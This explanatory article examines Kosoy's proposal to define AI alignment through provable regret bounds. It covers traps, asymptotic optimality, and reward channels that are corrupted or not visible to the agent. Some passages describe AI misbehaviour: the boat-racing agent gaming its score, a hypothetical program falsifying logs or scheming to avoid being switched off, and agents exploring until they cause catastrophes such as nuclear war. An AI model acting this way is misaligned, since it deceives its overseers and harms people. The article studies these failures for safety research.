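# Can regret minimization define an aligned agent?

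## What regret is, and the proposal to define alignment by it

In decision theory and machine learning, regret is the difference between what some benchmark way of acting would have achieved and what an agent actually achieved. The statistician Herbert Robbins brought the measure into the study of sequential experiments in 1952. William R. Thompson had raised the underlying problem in 1933, when he asked how a medical trial should divide patients between two treatments while the doctors are still learning which works better. They can't learn which treatment is worse without giving it to some patients, and regret is the sum of the losses across all the patients who receive it.

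AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that pursue what the people they serve actually value. Since 2017 several researchers, especially Vanessa Kosoy, have proposed using regret to define alignment. Under this definition, an AI is aligned if its regret can be proved to stay low, with gains and losses measured by the standards of the people it serves.

### The basic vocabulary

For example, a program might send out a pharmacy's parcels, one a day, by one of two couriers. The program is the *agent*, which chooses actions based on what it has observed. The couriers, roads and customers make up the *environment*, which produces observations and consequences after each action. A *policy* is a rule that says what the agent does after any history of actions and observations, such as "use courier A until a parcel arrives late, then always use courier B".

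A *reward* is a number given for a single step, here 1 for a parcel that arrives on time and 0 for one that doesn't. *Utility* is the value of a whole course of events. In the simplest case it is the sum of the rewards, but it can be any function of what happens, including one whose value the agent never receives as a signal. When the future has no fixed end, theorists usually weight later rewards by a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, so that a reward t days away counts γ^t times as much as one today. With γ = 0.99, an on-time parcel a hundred days away counts about 0.37, and the weights for all days add up to 100, so the agent behaves roughly as if it had a horizon of a hundred days.

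A *Markov decision process* is an environment with a set of states, in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward, regardless of earlier history. For example, if courier B's depot clogs up when the pharmacy uses it too often, the backlog is a state, and today's choice of courier affects tomorrow's likely results. If nothing carries over from one day to the next, one state is enough. *Gaussian Processes and Statistical Decision-making in Non-Euclidean Spaces* (2022) defines a multi-armed bandit as a Markov decision process with a single state. A *prior* is the set of probabilities an agent gives its hypotheses before it sees any evidence, such as 90 per cent that B is the better courier and 10 per cent that A is.

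### Regret as a formula

Write μ for the environment, π for the agent's policy, π′ for the benchmark policy, or *comparator*, and U for utility. Then

$$\text{Regret}(\pi,\mu) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{\mu,\pi'}[U] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\mu,\pi}[U],$$

the comparator's expected utility minus the agent's.

Suppose courier A delivers on time with probability 0.6 and courier B with probability 0.8, and the program chooses one of them to deliver a parcel each day for 100 days. Someone who knew these probabilities would use B every day and expect 80 punctual parcels. Starting without them, the program tries A on 10 days and uses B on the other 90, for an expected 10 × 0.6 + 90 × 0.8 = 78 punctual parcels. Its regret is the difference, 2 parcels. Equivalently, each use of A loses an expected 0.2 of a parcel, so ten uses lose 2. In every bandit problem, regret equals each option's expected shortfall per round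 relative to the best option, times the expected number of rounds the agent spends on it, summed over the options. The difficulty therefore lies in how often a learner must try an inferior option before it has enough evidence to drop it.

The comparator in this calculation is the courier with the better average. Comparing the program with whichever courier turned out to have the better record gives a different quantity. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) illustrates the difference with a case in which every option is a fair coin. With two such couriers over 100 days, every policy yields 50 punctual parcels on average, so there is no skill to measure. But the luckier of two fair coins comes up heads about 52.8 times in 100 on average. Against that benchmark the program has an average regret of 2.8, all of it noise. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012),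 in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, prefer the comparison of averages, which they call pseudo-regret, partly for this reason. Random fluctuations over n rounds are of order √n, and in general no bound on the hindsight version can be smaller than that, whereas a good algorithm can keep pseudo-regret to order log n. Kosoy's definition also compares expected utilities.

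A *regret bound* is a proved upper limit on regret. The usual minimum requirement is that it be *sublinear*, meaning that regret per round goes to zero as the number of rounds grows. A program that tries courier A every tenth day forever doesn't meet this requirement, because its regret is 2 after 100 days and 200 after 10,000, always 0.02 a day. If its trials of A grow only with the square root of time (10 in the first 100 days, 100 in the first 10,000), its regret after 10,000 days is 20, or 0.002 a day. In the long run, such a program almost always picks the better courier. But sublinearity doesn't limit how long this takes, and an agent may lose most of what it could have gained before it becomes optimal. With discounting, the corresponding requirement is that the lost share of total value go to zero as γ approaches 1. This form, which Kosoy usually uses, measures early losses on the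 same scale as everything else.

### Worst-case and Bayesian regret

So far the environment has been fixed, but the agent has to choose a policy without knowing which environment it is in, and a policy with no regret in one environment may do badly in another. Two common measures summarize a policy's regret across environments as a single number. *Worst-case regret* is the largest regret over all the environments under consideration, and *Bayesian regret* is the average, weighted by a prior over them.

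Bayesian regret and worst-case regret can rank policies in opposite order. Suppose there are two possible worlds. In the first, B is the 0.8 courier and A the 0.6 courier, and in the second the figures are swapped. The prior probability of the first world is 90 per cent. The policy "always B" has no regret in the first world and a regret of 20 in the second, so over 100 days its Bayesian regret is 2 and its worst-case regret is 20. A more careful policy uses each courier for ten days and then stays with the one that did better. The ten days with the worse courier add 2 to its regret, and there is about a one-in-six chance that it settles on the wrong courier and adds 16 more, so its regret is roughly 4.6 in either world. "Always B" is therefore the better policy by Bayesian regret and much the worse one by worst-case regret.

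The two measures are still connected. Regret against the best policy is never negative, so the regret in any one world is at most the Bayesian regret divided by that world's prior probability. For the world with prior probability 0.1, this limit is 2 ÷ 0.1 = 20, which is exactly the regret of "always B" there. A bound on Bayesian regret therefore limits regret much more tightly in probable worlds than in very improbable ones.

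Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, argues that a theory of agents needs guarantees for each environment separately. She starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which weighs all computable environments by their simplicity and maximises expected reward. By definition, AIXI does as well as possible on average over those environments, but the average alone gives no reason to expect such an agent to do well in the one universe people live in. She also argues that an agent has learned a fact when its behaviour is the best possible given that fact, which is what a bound for each hypothesis expresses. As looser evidence, she points out that evolution selected humans for gathering berries and running from lions, and they turned out able to write code and design rockets. She takes this as a hint that some guarantee of this kind holds for intelligent agents,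 though it is at most a hint because a single species is a small sample.

### Why regret needs a comparator

Expected utility needs no benchmark. We can say that the courier program is expected to deliver 78 parcels on time without comparing it to anything else. In a known environment with a fixed comparator, regret adds nothing to expected utility. The comparator's term is a constant, so whatever minimises regret also maximises expected utility.

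The benchmark is useful when the environment is unknown. A result of 78 parcels is excellent if 80 were achievable, but not if 100 were. In a city where all couriers are terrible, 10 might be the best anyone could do. No fixed target for expected utility is sensible in all these cities, but coming within 5 parcels of what was achievable is a reasonable requirement in each.

A drawback of regret is that it depends heavily on the comparator. The program's regret is 2 measured against "always B" and −18 against "always A", which yields 60. Low regret against a comparator as weak as "always A" is worthless. A comparator with perfect foresight would choose a punctual courier every day there is one. If the couriers' delays are independent, at least one of them is on time with probability 0.92, so this comparator gets 92 parcels and the program's regret is 14. No learner without foresight could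 come close to that benchmark, so low regret against it is unattainable.

### The 2018 proposal

In 2018 Kosoy set out a research agenda for alignment built on this theory. She calls it learning-theoretic, after the branch of mathematics that studies how much data and computation a learner needs. The agenda measures regret against the utility the agent could expect if it had known its environment from the start. An upper bound on this regret guarantees performance on some reward function. Kosoy observed that if that reward function is the one people care about, the guarantee is to some extent also a guarantee of alignment.

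Suppose a theorem established that the courier program's regret, counted in parcels that customers receive on time, is at most 5 over 100 days in every environment of a certain class. The theorem would rule out every policy under which customers lose more than 5 on-time parcels in expectation in any of those environments, whatever the cause. Without anyone having to list the possible causes first, it would cover bad statistics, a falsified delivery log and a scheme to keep the pharmacist from switching the program off, provided that the loss shows up in the utility.

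This definition may seem empty, because if we assume the reward is the right one, an agent that collects a lot of it does the right thing. Kosoy replies that the regret bound must hold for the true reward even if the agent has no direct access to it.

In a variant of the example, no algorithm can achieve low regret, because the program sees only the couriers' scans. These record 95 per cent of courier A's parcels and 80 per cent of courier B's as "delivered on time". In one possible world both couriers scan honestly, and A is better. In another, B is honest but A scans late parcels as punctual and delivers only 60 per cent on time. The scans are the same in both worlds, so any policy uses A equally often in both. Compared with using the better courier, each use of B adds an average of 0.15 late parcels in the first world, and each use of A adds 0.2 in the second. The best compromise is to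 use A on about 43 days in 100, which still adds about 8.6 late parcels every hundred days in either world, with no improvement over time. Low regret therefore requires something more, such as a pharmacist who sometimes rings the customers or picks the courier herself, and a regret bound then amounts to a proof that the addition is enough. When Kosoy wrote the agenda, she already had two set-ups of this kind, both of which let the agent hand some decisions to a human.

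The words "to some extent" are needed for two reasons. First, the bound has to be small on a scale that matters. Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain's learning algorithms for AI safety, gives a deliberately silly example in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*: if the objective is not to kill anyone, a guaranteed good score means only that the AI won't kill too many people. The bound limits the total loss but not how that loss is distributed. Second, as Byrnes describes the framework, both the desired property and the proof concern the AI's intended output channel, so the theorem wouldn't cover an AI that acted on the world by exploiting a bug in its operating system. Kosoy's suggested remedy is to run the AI entirely on encrypted data, which is at present extremely slow.

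The agenda also has a more ambitious aim. Kosoy hoped that the right regret bound would serve as a rigorous definition of intelligence, meaning the ability to promote one's goals effectively in a world one doesn't fully know. Having certain values would then mean, more or less, being intelligent with respect to them, and an aligned AI would be one that is intelligent with respect to its users' values. On this view, alignment is part of the general theory of agents, so Kosoy expects most of the mathematics to be the same as for any learner.

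### Desired properties first

In most work on AI safety, researchers start from a type of algorithm, such as today's neural networks or a model of the human brain, and ask how to make it safe. Byrnes calls this "algorithms-first" and contrasts it with Kosoy's "desiderata-first" approach, which is to state precisely which property would make a system safe and then look for algorithms that provably have it. Kosoy uses a particular algorithm mostly to prove that the property is attainable, and is ready to discard the algorithm afterwards.

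Kosoy's reasoning is that humanity may get only one attempt at the first very powerful AI, so trial and error on the real system may not be an option. Experiments with weaker systems help, but without a theory it is hard to know whether their results carry over to larger systems, other designs or new situations. In her 2023 restatement, she says that a proof about a model doesn't bring certainty, since a provably secure protocol doesn't protect a user whose password is their birthday. But once there is a proof, the remaining task is to become confident in its assumptions. She thinks this is a much better position than relying on a chain of heuristic steps, any of which may hide an unstated assumption.

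Byrnes doubts that this proposal removes the hard part of the problem. People who worry about advanced AI have a list of specific failures, such as systems that come to pursue a proxy for their objective, and systems whose goals lose their meaning when their picture of the world changes. Published proofs of regret bounds hardly ever mention these failures. Byrnes argues that if a class of algorithms is prone to one of them, no good regret bound holds for that class until someone adds a specific fix, and anyone proving the bound will have to discuss the failure and the fix at length. Kosoy, in replies he prints alongside, compares the matter to cryptography. A proof that a protocol is sound covers every possible attack within the model without going through them one by one, though it takes a lot of work and rests on unproved assumptions. She adds that she does use the list of failures to check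 whether she has accidentally assumed a problem away.

The two positions are closer than they look, because Byrnes's argument is about how hard it will be to prove a regret bound for the algorithms people will actually build, not about whether low regret can define alignment. He may well be right about the difficulty. But one can define a sound bridge without listing the ways bridges fail, even if the engineer who certifies one has to know them.

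The approach is still in use. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, a funding proposal for her research group CORAL, Kosoy lists as one aim of the theory a formal proof that alignment protocols work under clearly stated assumptions. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also uses the vocabulary of regret. In *Learning Theory*, AISI lists as an open problem how to let an AI pass on questions it might get dangerously wrong while "overall regret to the human remains bounded". AISI also warns there that a bound on average regret still allows single errors, a serious limitation wherever one error can do great harm.

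### Four questions for any such definition

Regret depends on which policy the agent is compared with. The 2018 agenda compares the agent with one that knew its environment from the start. A pharmacist might accept a weaker guarantee, such as that a program never does worse than she would on her own, and she might find that guarantee easier to believe.

One must decide whose utility goes into the formula, because the pharmacist and her customers may want different things. One must also decide whether to score the agent by the facts or by the user's own beliefs, because any of these people may be wrong about what a given action would lead to. There is also a technical problem, since standard theory defines utility over what the agent observes, while people care about many things they never observe. Kosoy's example is the number of people who suffer from malaria.

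Another problem is that some mistakes can't be undone. A learner finds out which option is worse by trying it, which is harmless when the worst result is a late parcel but ruinous if one option is to cancel courier B's contract for good. Kosoy (2019) points out in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* that most known regret bounds assume either that the agent can start afresh at intervals or that the environment contains no such traps.

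A proof that assumes one of the agent's hypotheses is true gives no assurance when all of them are false. For example, a program that models each courier as having a fixed probability of being on time has no hypothesis for a courier who is punctual only while the pharmacy is checking. The pharmacist can't rely on such a proof for that courier.

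## Irreversible mistakes and why no agent has low regret everywhere

The safest guarantee would hold in every possible environment, because nobody would need to know in advance what the world is like. Before Kosoy set out her agenda, Hutter and several collaborators had studied how much any agent can achieve under such general conditions, starting with AIXI.

AIXI considers every environment whose probabilities a computer program can calculate, including those that change over time, show the agent only a fraction of their state, or contain fatal hazards. An environment ν has a prior weight w(ν) of about 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it, so each extra bit halves the weight. AIXI updates the weights by Bayes' rule after every observation and follows the policy π that maximises

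$$\sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\,V_\nu^{\pi},$$

where V is the expected discounted reward of π in ν. No computer can carry out this calculation, so AIXI serves only as a theoretical ideal. But even with unlimited computing power, neither AIXI nor any other agent has sublinear regret in all of these environments.

### The two-button proof

Suppose an agent must press one of two buttons, A or B, at the first step. From then on, it gets a reward of 1 at every step if it pressed the good button and 0 if it pressed the other, whatever it does later. The good button is A in world 1 and B in world 2.

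Before the press, both worlds look the same to the agent, so it presses A with the same probability p in both. A comparator that knows which world it is in collects T over T steps. The agent's expected reward is pT in world 1 and (1 − p)T in world 2, so its regret is (1 − p)T in world 1 and pT in world 2. These regrets add up to T, so regret in the worse world is at least T/2, or one half per step. Since short programs compute both worlds, AIXI's class contains both, and no policy has sublinear regret on the whole class. Kosoy uses such a pair of worlds in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) reaches the same conclusion about general environments.

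Discounted regret and Bayesian regret lead to the same result. With discounting, the agent loses at least half of the total value in whichever world it does worse in, however close γ is to 1. If the agent gives world 1 a probability of 90 per cent, its best policy is to press A, and its Bayesian regret is T/10, which grows in proportion to time.

The state with permanent reward 0 is a *trap*, meaning that the agent can never recover the lost value, so its regret grows in proportion to time. Whether a state is a trap depends partly on how one describes the agent's uncertainty, as Kosoy pointed out in 2018. Suppose there is only one world, in which a fair coin decides which button is good. A comparator that knows this world knows only that the coin is fair. Like every agent, it expects a total reward of T/2, so regret is zero. But the agent's prospects are the same as if there were two equally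 probable worlds. A theorist could therefore remove traps on paper by redescribing ignorance as chance. A regret bound means little unless one knows which facts the comparator has.

### Optimal from here on

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, studied a weaker requirement. Write h for the history so far and V^π(h) for the discounted reward the agent can still expect from that point, on a scale from 0 to 1. Write V*(h) for the most that any policy could expect from the same point. The agent is *asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment of the class,

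$$V^{*}(h) - V^{\pi}(h) \;\to\; 0$$

as time goes on. In the strong version the gap itself has to vanish. In the weak version only its average over time has to vanish, so the agent may make infinitely many bad mistakes as long as they take up a shrinking share of the time.

The comparator here starts from the agent's current situation, so past losses don't count. After pressing the wrong button, the agent gets 0 whatever it does, so no policy could do better and the agent counts as optimal. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledged that an agent that walks into an inescapable "hell" meets their definition, and they thought this was unavoidable when learning in environments that contain such states.

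The requirement is still hard to meet, because the agent must keep looking for opportunities it may have missed. AIXI can stop looking. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, illustrate this with a simplified agent of the same kind. One action always gives a reward of ½. The other gives 0 until it changes at some unknown step, and 1 afterwards. The agent assigns a probability of ½ to the change never happening, ¼ to its having happened at the start, and the remaining ¼ to all later steps together. With γ = 0.9, trying the uncertain action once at the start is worth about 0.59, against 0.5 for never trying it. After a failed attempt at step 100, the agent is 99 per cent sure that the change will never happen, and another attempt is worth at most 0.46. It never tries again, so if the change happens at step 1,000, it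 misses half of the available reward from then on.

Lattimore and Hutter proved that, for any computable discounting rule, no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. In one environment, "up" always gives a reward of ½ and "down" gives 0, so a strongly optimal agent must eventually stop taking long runs of "down". But another computable environment is identical up to that point, except that a long enough run of "down" would then lead to a reward of 1 at every later step. The agent never discovers this, and its value always stays at least a quarter below the best possible.

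Agents that randomise can do better because they can keep exploring at unpredictable, increasingly rare moments. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) analyses a method that goes back to Thompson's 1933 work on medical trials. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. The probability it assigns to the true environment never sinks to zero, so it keeps drawing that environment and learning what the best policy does there. Leike and colleagues proved that the expected gap goes to zero in every environment of the class. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) presents a randomised agent that achieves the strong version, provided it looks only a bounded distance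 ahead.

To get from there to sublinear regret, Leike and colleagues had to assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes. Their condition compares an agent that has always followed the best policy with one that behaves as badly as possible for t steps and then switches to it. As t grows, the difference between the rewards the two can expect from then on must go to zero. The two-button example fails this condition. Leike and colleagues also warned against giving asymptotic optimality too much weight, since an asymptotically optimal agent has to "explore all the traps because they might contain ...".

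### Exploring until destruction

Cohen and colleagues proved a formal version of that warning. They assume that no agent can keep getting near-maximal reward forever in the real world. Then, for any event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will with probability 1 either cause it or lose the ability to cause it.

The proof considers any behaviour that a program can describe, such as driving at full speed towards a cliff for ten seconds, in any situation that keeps recurring. Suppose the agent does this 50 times and never again. Some computable world matches the real one exactly until the 51st time, then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent would have the same experiences in that world, so it would never make the 51st attempt and would not be asymptotically optimal there. An agent that is asymptotically optimal in every computable world must therefore keep trying every such behaviour.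 If one of them has at least a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of surviving 500 attempts is at most about 0.7 per cent, and it goes to zero with further attempts.

The agent avoids destroying itself only if opportunities to do so stop arising. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world with no way left to destroy itself must have lost most of its abilities. The theorem covers any event, including disasters for people, so an agent with this guarantee would eventually cause every catastrophe that it remained able to cause.

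The theorem doesn't establish when the disaster will happen, and it depends on a class of hypotheses so wide that, for any dangerous action, it includes a world where that action leads to a great reward. An agent that could rule out such worlds beforehand would have no reason to keep testing for them. One co-author recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, a possibility he never tested. AIXI eventually stops exploring, which looks like a defect by the standard of asymptotic optimality but seems reasonable to Cohen and colleagues given their result. They require only that their own agent do at least as well in the long run as a human mentor who explores for it.

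A definition of alignment can't require low regret in every environment, because no agent can achieve it. Even the weaker goal of eventually acting well in every environment makes an agent dangerous. The definition therefore has to restrict the environments, give the agent extra information, or judge the agent against a weaker standard than the best possible policy.

### Resets and the diameter

Most learning theory restricts the environments. A common method is to divide time into episodes, which Kosoy says can take two forms. In one, the environment returns to its starting state after each episode, as a board game does. In the other, nothing resets, but regret in each episode is measured against the best result still possible after the earlier ones, so an agent that wrecks its equipment in the first week may have no regret from the second week on. Kosoy observes that algorithms with low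 regret of this sort in sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they explore at random. That is acceptable in a computer game but not for a spaceship or in surgery, unless engineers can train the system in a simulation that captures everything important.

In problems without episodes, theorists usually assume that the agent can get from any state to any other. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, measure how easily it can do so by the *diameter* D. For each pair of states, the fastest policy takes some average time to get from one to the other, and the diameter is the longest of these times. The diameter of the pharmacy's problem is at least ten days if a backlog at courier B's depot takes ten days to clear, and it is infinite if the pharmacy can lose courier B for good.

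Their algorithm, UCRL2, is an optimist. It considers all the Markov decision processes that fit its observations so far, picks the one that allows the highest average reward, and follows the best policy for it. If the guess was right, the agent does well, and if it was wrong, the agent learns something. It revises its guess whenever it has used some action in some state as often since the last revision as in all the time before. For S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1, Jaksch and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

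$$\text{Regret} \;\le\; 34\,D\,S\,\sqrt{A\,T\,\log(T/\delta)}.$$

The bound is sublinear because it grows only slightly faster than √T. It includes the factor D because a wrong guess may take the agent to a bad part of the environment, from which it needs up to D steps to return. If the diameter is infinite, the formula gives no guarantee, and Jaksch and colleagues think that a finite diameter is necessary for any interesting bound against the best policy. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) still makes this assumption. It studies environments in which all states remain reachable, and it bounds the unavoidable regret from above by an expression containing the cube of the diameter.

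The diameter can be infinite just because the agent can't reach some states, which isn't necessarily dangerous. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) analyses a case in which an action leads to a better state with either a tiny probability or probability zero. An agent with no prior knowledge can't tell which, so it has to keep trying the action. This rules out regret of order log T, but sublinear regret of order √T is still possible.

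Even with a finite diameter, a regret bound may be useless in practice. Suppose the pharmacy's problem has two states, two couriers and a diameter of 10, and take δ = 0.01. For about the first 20 million rounds, the bound is larger than T, the most anyone could lose. At one parcel a day, that is 55,000 years. Much of this delay comes from loose constants in the proof, but some problems are slow to learn, as Kosoy shows with a password game in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*. The agent types digits, each 0 or 1, into a terminal, gets a reward only for the correct password, and can start again after every failure. With 20 digits, the agent can reach any state within a few dozen steps, and a short program describes the game. But there are about a million possible passwords, and an agent that tries them one by one needs about ten million keystrokes on average.

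### What sublinear regret still allows

Even in an environment without traps, a good regret bound can permit serious harm. Suppose an agent's regret is at most 200 over 10,000 rounds, with rewards between 0 and 1. The agent satisfies this bound if it matches the comparator in 9,800 rounds and fails completely in the other 200. The bound therefore allows 200 extra late deliveries if each round is a parcel delivery, or 200 fatal overdoses if each round is a decision about the dose of a dangerous drug.

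Giving deaths a much worse score doesn't solve the problem, because, as Jaksch and colleagues note, their regret bounds grow in proportion to the range of the rewards. If the pharmacist scores a late parcel as −1 and a fatal mix-up as −1,000,000, a bound of 200 becomes 200 million, which still allows 200 deaths. To make even one death unlikely, the original bound would have to be far below 1, but bounds of this type grow with time.

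Sublinear regret is therefore a satisfactory goal only where no single failure matters much. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a setting *low-stakes* if people care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only the system's average behaviour over long periods matters. People then have time to notice bad decisions and retrain the system before those decisions do much harm. A trap is the opposite extreme, as in the two-button world, where one decision can lose the agent everything it could have gained.

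### Is our world forgiving enough?

In her 2018 agenda, Kosoy asked how humanity has avoided traps so far, given that no learner can avoid them in every world. Prior knowledge is part of the answer, since parents keep exploring children from the worst dangers and genes carry information accumulated through evolution. But earlier generations also had to survive while acquiring that knowledge. Kosoy tentatively hypothesized that people live in a relatively favourable environment, where a single person or small group can hardly lead all of humanity into a trap, and large numbers of people rarely try the same unusual course together. Human history would then resemble learning in episodes, with each life as one episode.

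A researcher who commented on the agenda objected that people avoid traps by thinking, and gave the ban on ozone-destroying CFCs and the avoidance of nuclear war as examples. The researcher argued that nobody could prevent nuclear war by trial and error, and that nobody would want an agent that starts wars to test theories of deterrence. Kosoy agreed that nobody should run that experiment. She thought people already know enough from earlier experience to see that nuclear war is a bad idea, and that a good learning algorithm would use such knowledge too. She wanted to characterise the environments in which this always works, meaning those where someone who has studied the earlier layers of reality can safely explore the next one.

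The critic replied that Thompson sampling could lead the agent to start a nuclear war. Suppose the agent assigns a 5 per cent probability to the hypothesis that nuclear war would be good, perhaps because it would eliminate other destructive technologies for a long time. Under Thompson sampling, the agent then has a 5 per cent chance of starting a war in each learning period. Unless it changes its mind, war is more likely than not within 14 periods. Kosoy answered that the agent would presumably discard the pro-war hypothesis before starting a war, because its initial policy, which leans towards peace, would lose value much faster if that hypothesis were true. She offered this as an idea that someone might formalise.

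The critic proposed giving up guarantees for each environment and instead maximising expected utility under a well-chosen prior, as AIXI does. This approach doesn't require ruling out either of the two button worlds. Kosoy objected that agents with simple priors can be paranoid. If such an agent finds it plausible that lifting its left arm leads to hell, it will never lift the arm and never learn otherwise. The scientists who first experimented with electricity and chemical reactions arguably couldn't have shown that their experiments wouldn't destroy the world. They went ahead, and she took their success as a sign that some optimism is part of rationality. She also pointed out that in billions of years no gene sequence had destroyed all life on Earth. The critic answered that most species have died out, and that a disaster that killed 99 per cent of humanity would be unacceptable even if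 the rest could rebuild.

The historical record is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would be left to report a fatal experiment. Kosoy remarked that her hypothesis didn't bode well for surviving AI. If people have been safe because small groups were too weak to ruin everything, they may not stay safe once a technology makes such groups strong enough. The critic was right that an algorithm with a guarantee only for forgiving environments isn't thereby safe in our world, since ours may not be forgiving. But the critic also conceded that it takes some explaining why any simple prior should work well in our world, and Kosoy was asking for that explanation.

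Kosoy's 2023 text outlines a more cautious approach, the *expanding safety envelope*. The agent starts with actions known to be safe and uses them to discover further safe actions, which may reveal more. Its comparator is the best policy that uses only safe actions the agent could have discovered this way. With a rich set of hypotheses, however, the agent can establish only approximately that a new action is safe.

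### Planning when mistakes are permanent

The critic's proposal is also hard to compute. In 2018 Kosoy suspected that no feasible algorithm can approach the best policy under a given prior when there are traps, but she had no proof. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* she reports that even approximating this policy is NP-hard, including for a small number of deterministic hypotheses. A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has a fast algorithm.

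For example, suppose the pharmacy has to accept or refuse 60 permanent contracts, one a day, and sees no results until it has dealt with the last one. It has 200 equally probable hypotheses about what it needs to survive. Each has the form "accept contract 2 or refuse contract 5", with different contracts and choices. If the pharmacy knew which hypothesis was true, planning would be trivial. Otherwise, its best policy is the one that satisfies as many of the 200 conditions as possible. Finding that policy is a standard NP-hard problem called MAX-2-SAT, and 60 contracts allow more than a billion billion combinations. The difficulty arises because the contracts are permanent. If the pharmacy could change them later, it could try satisfying one condition at a time until it found one that worked, which would take at most 200 attempts.

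An agent might settle for a policy that is nearly as good as the best one. Kosoy proposed studying how close a fast algorithm can get, and named Subhash Khot's *Unique Games Conjecture* as a possible source of limits. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the conjecture, and a computer has checked the proof. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson 2026) explains that, as a result, for a wide range of optimisation problems it is NP-hard to get even slightly closer to the optimum than semidefinite programming does. This standard technique replaces yes-or-no choices with continuous quantities.

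MAX-2-SAT is one of these problems. Fast algorithms can guarantee about 94 per cent of the best achievable result, and the proof confirms the conjecture that they can't do better, provided that NP-hard problems have no fast algorithms. No fast planner can therefore guarantee more than about 94 per cent of the best expected value in every problem like the pharmacy's contracts. Planning with traps in general may be much harder. Kosoy left open whether it belongs to a class of problems beyond NP, and thought an exact limit of this sort much less likely if it does.

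## Rewards the agent cannot see

Algorithms such as UCRL2 receive the true reward after every action and learn from it. In practice, an agent gets a number from a sensor, a program or a human judge, and the number can be wrong. In 2016 Dario Amodei and Jack Clark trained an agent to play a boat-racing game. It found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit the same targets, and it scored well there while losing every race. Such an agent may have no regret measured in points but nearly the maximum regret measured by what its designers wanted. It could therefore satisfy a bound on regret in the observed reward and still fail at the intended task, even though nothing in the game is a trap.

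### Corrupted reward

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, built a model that keeps observed and true reward apart. Each state s of a Markov decision process has a true reward Ṙ(s) between 0 and 1, and a corruption function C that converts it into the reward the agent observes:

$$\hat R(s) \;=\; C_s\big(\dot R(s)\big).$$

This function leaves the reward unchanged in a healthy state but can change it in any way in a *corrupt* one. For example, if a household robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower, the function returns 1 there whatever the true reward is. Random noise would average out over many visits, but this error is the same every time. Regret is the comparator's expected sum of true rewards minus the agent's, and the comparator is chosen with knowledge of both the true rewards and the corruption.

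Suppose the agent can't rule out any true reward function or any corruption function. Take one world it might be in, replace every true reward r with 1 − r, and change the corruption so that the observed rewards come out as before. The agent has the same experiences in both worlds, so it behaves the same way, and over t steps its true rewards in the two worlds add up to t. The best policy in one world is therefore the worst in the other. From this Everitt and colleagues derive a no-free-lunch theorem, which is a proof that no method does well without assumptions about the problem. For any policy π and any class M of worlds this broad,

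$$\text{Reg}(M,\pi,t) \;\ge\; \tfrac12\,\max_{\pi'}\,\text{Reg}(M,\pi',t),$$

where Reg is worst-case regret and the maximum runs over all policies. No policy can more than halve the regret of the worst policy there is. The robot may suspect that the reward in the shower is false and bake cakes instead. But for all it knows, the reward for cakes is the false one and it belongs in the shower.

This is not very surprising, since a signal that may be corrupt in any way carries no information. Everitt and colleagues therefore add the strong assumptions that at most q states are corrupt, that the agent can reach every state and stay there, and that good states are plentiful, meaning that at least half of the states that might be corrupt have a true reward of 0.5 or more, at least 90 per cent have 0.1 or more, and so on. They then study an agent that maximises observed reward, and a more sophisticated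 agent that treats observed reward only as evidence and maximises the true reward it expects. If n states might be corrupt, both agents can have an average regret of 1 − 1/n per step forever, which is 0.9 for n = 10.

The sophisticated agent fails because, once it has visited every state, it settles on the one it prefers. Two corrupt states are enough to make this the worst possible choice, because in one world consistent with all its observations, the state it prefers has the lowest true reward and the state that looks worst has the highest. The agent minimizes Bayesian regret by construction, but low average regret over its prior doesn't prevent high regret in that world.

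Quantilization reduces the damage without better feedback. The quantilizing agent visits all the states, then picks one at random from those whose observed reward exceeds a threshold, and stays there. A maximiser goes straight to a corrupt state that looks best, while a random choice among many good-looking states will usually miss it. With |S| states in total and the right threshold, the average regret per step is at most

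$$1-\left(1-\sqrt{q/|S|}\right)^2,$$

or about 0.06 if one state in a thousand is corrupt. That is far better than 0.9, but the regret is still linear.

### What richer feedback restores

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns about the reward of a state only while it is in that state, so if a corrupt state shows a falsely high reward, the agent gets no evidence that the reward is wrong. Everitt and colleagues call feedback *decoupled* if the agent can also learn about one state while it is in another, for example when the robot asks someone in the kitchen about the shower.

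Suppose at most one of two states is corrupt, and in both the robot hears that state 1 is worth 0 and state 2 is worth 1. If this report were false, both states would have to be corrupt, so the robot can trust it. An ordinary agent hears only about the state it is in. It observes 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2, and can rule out only that both observations are wrong.

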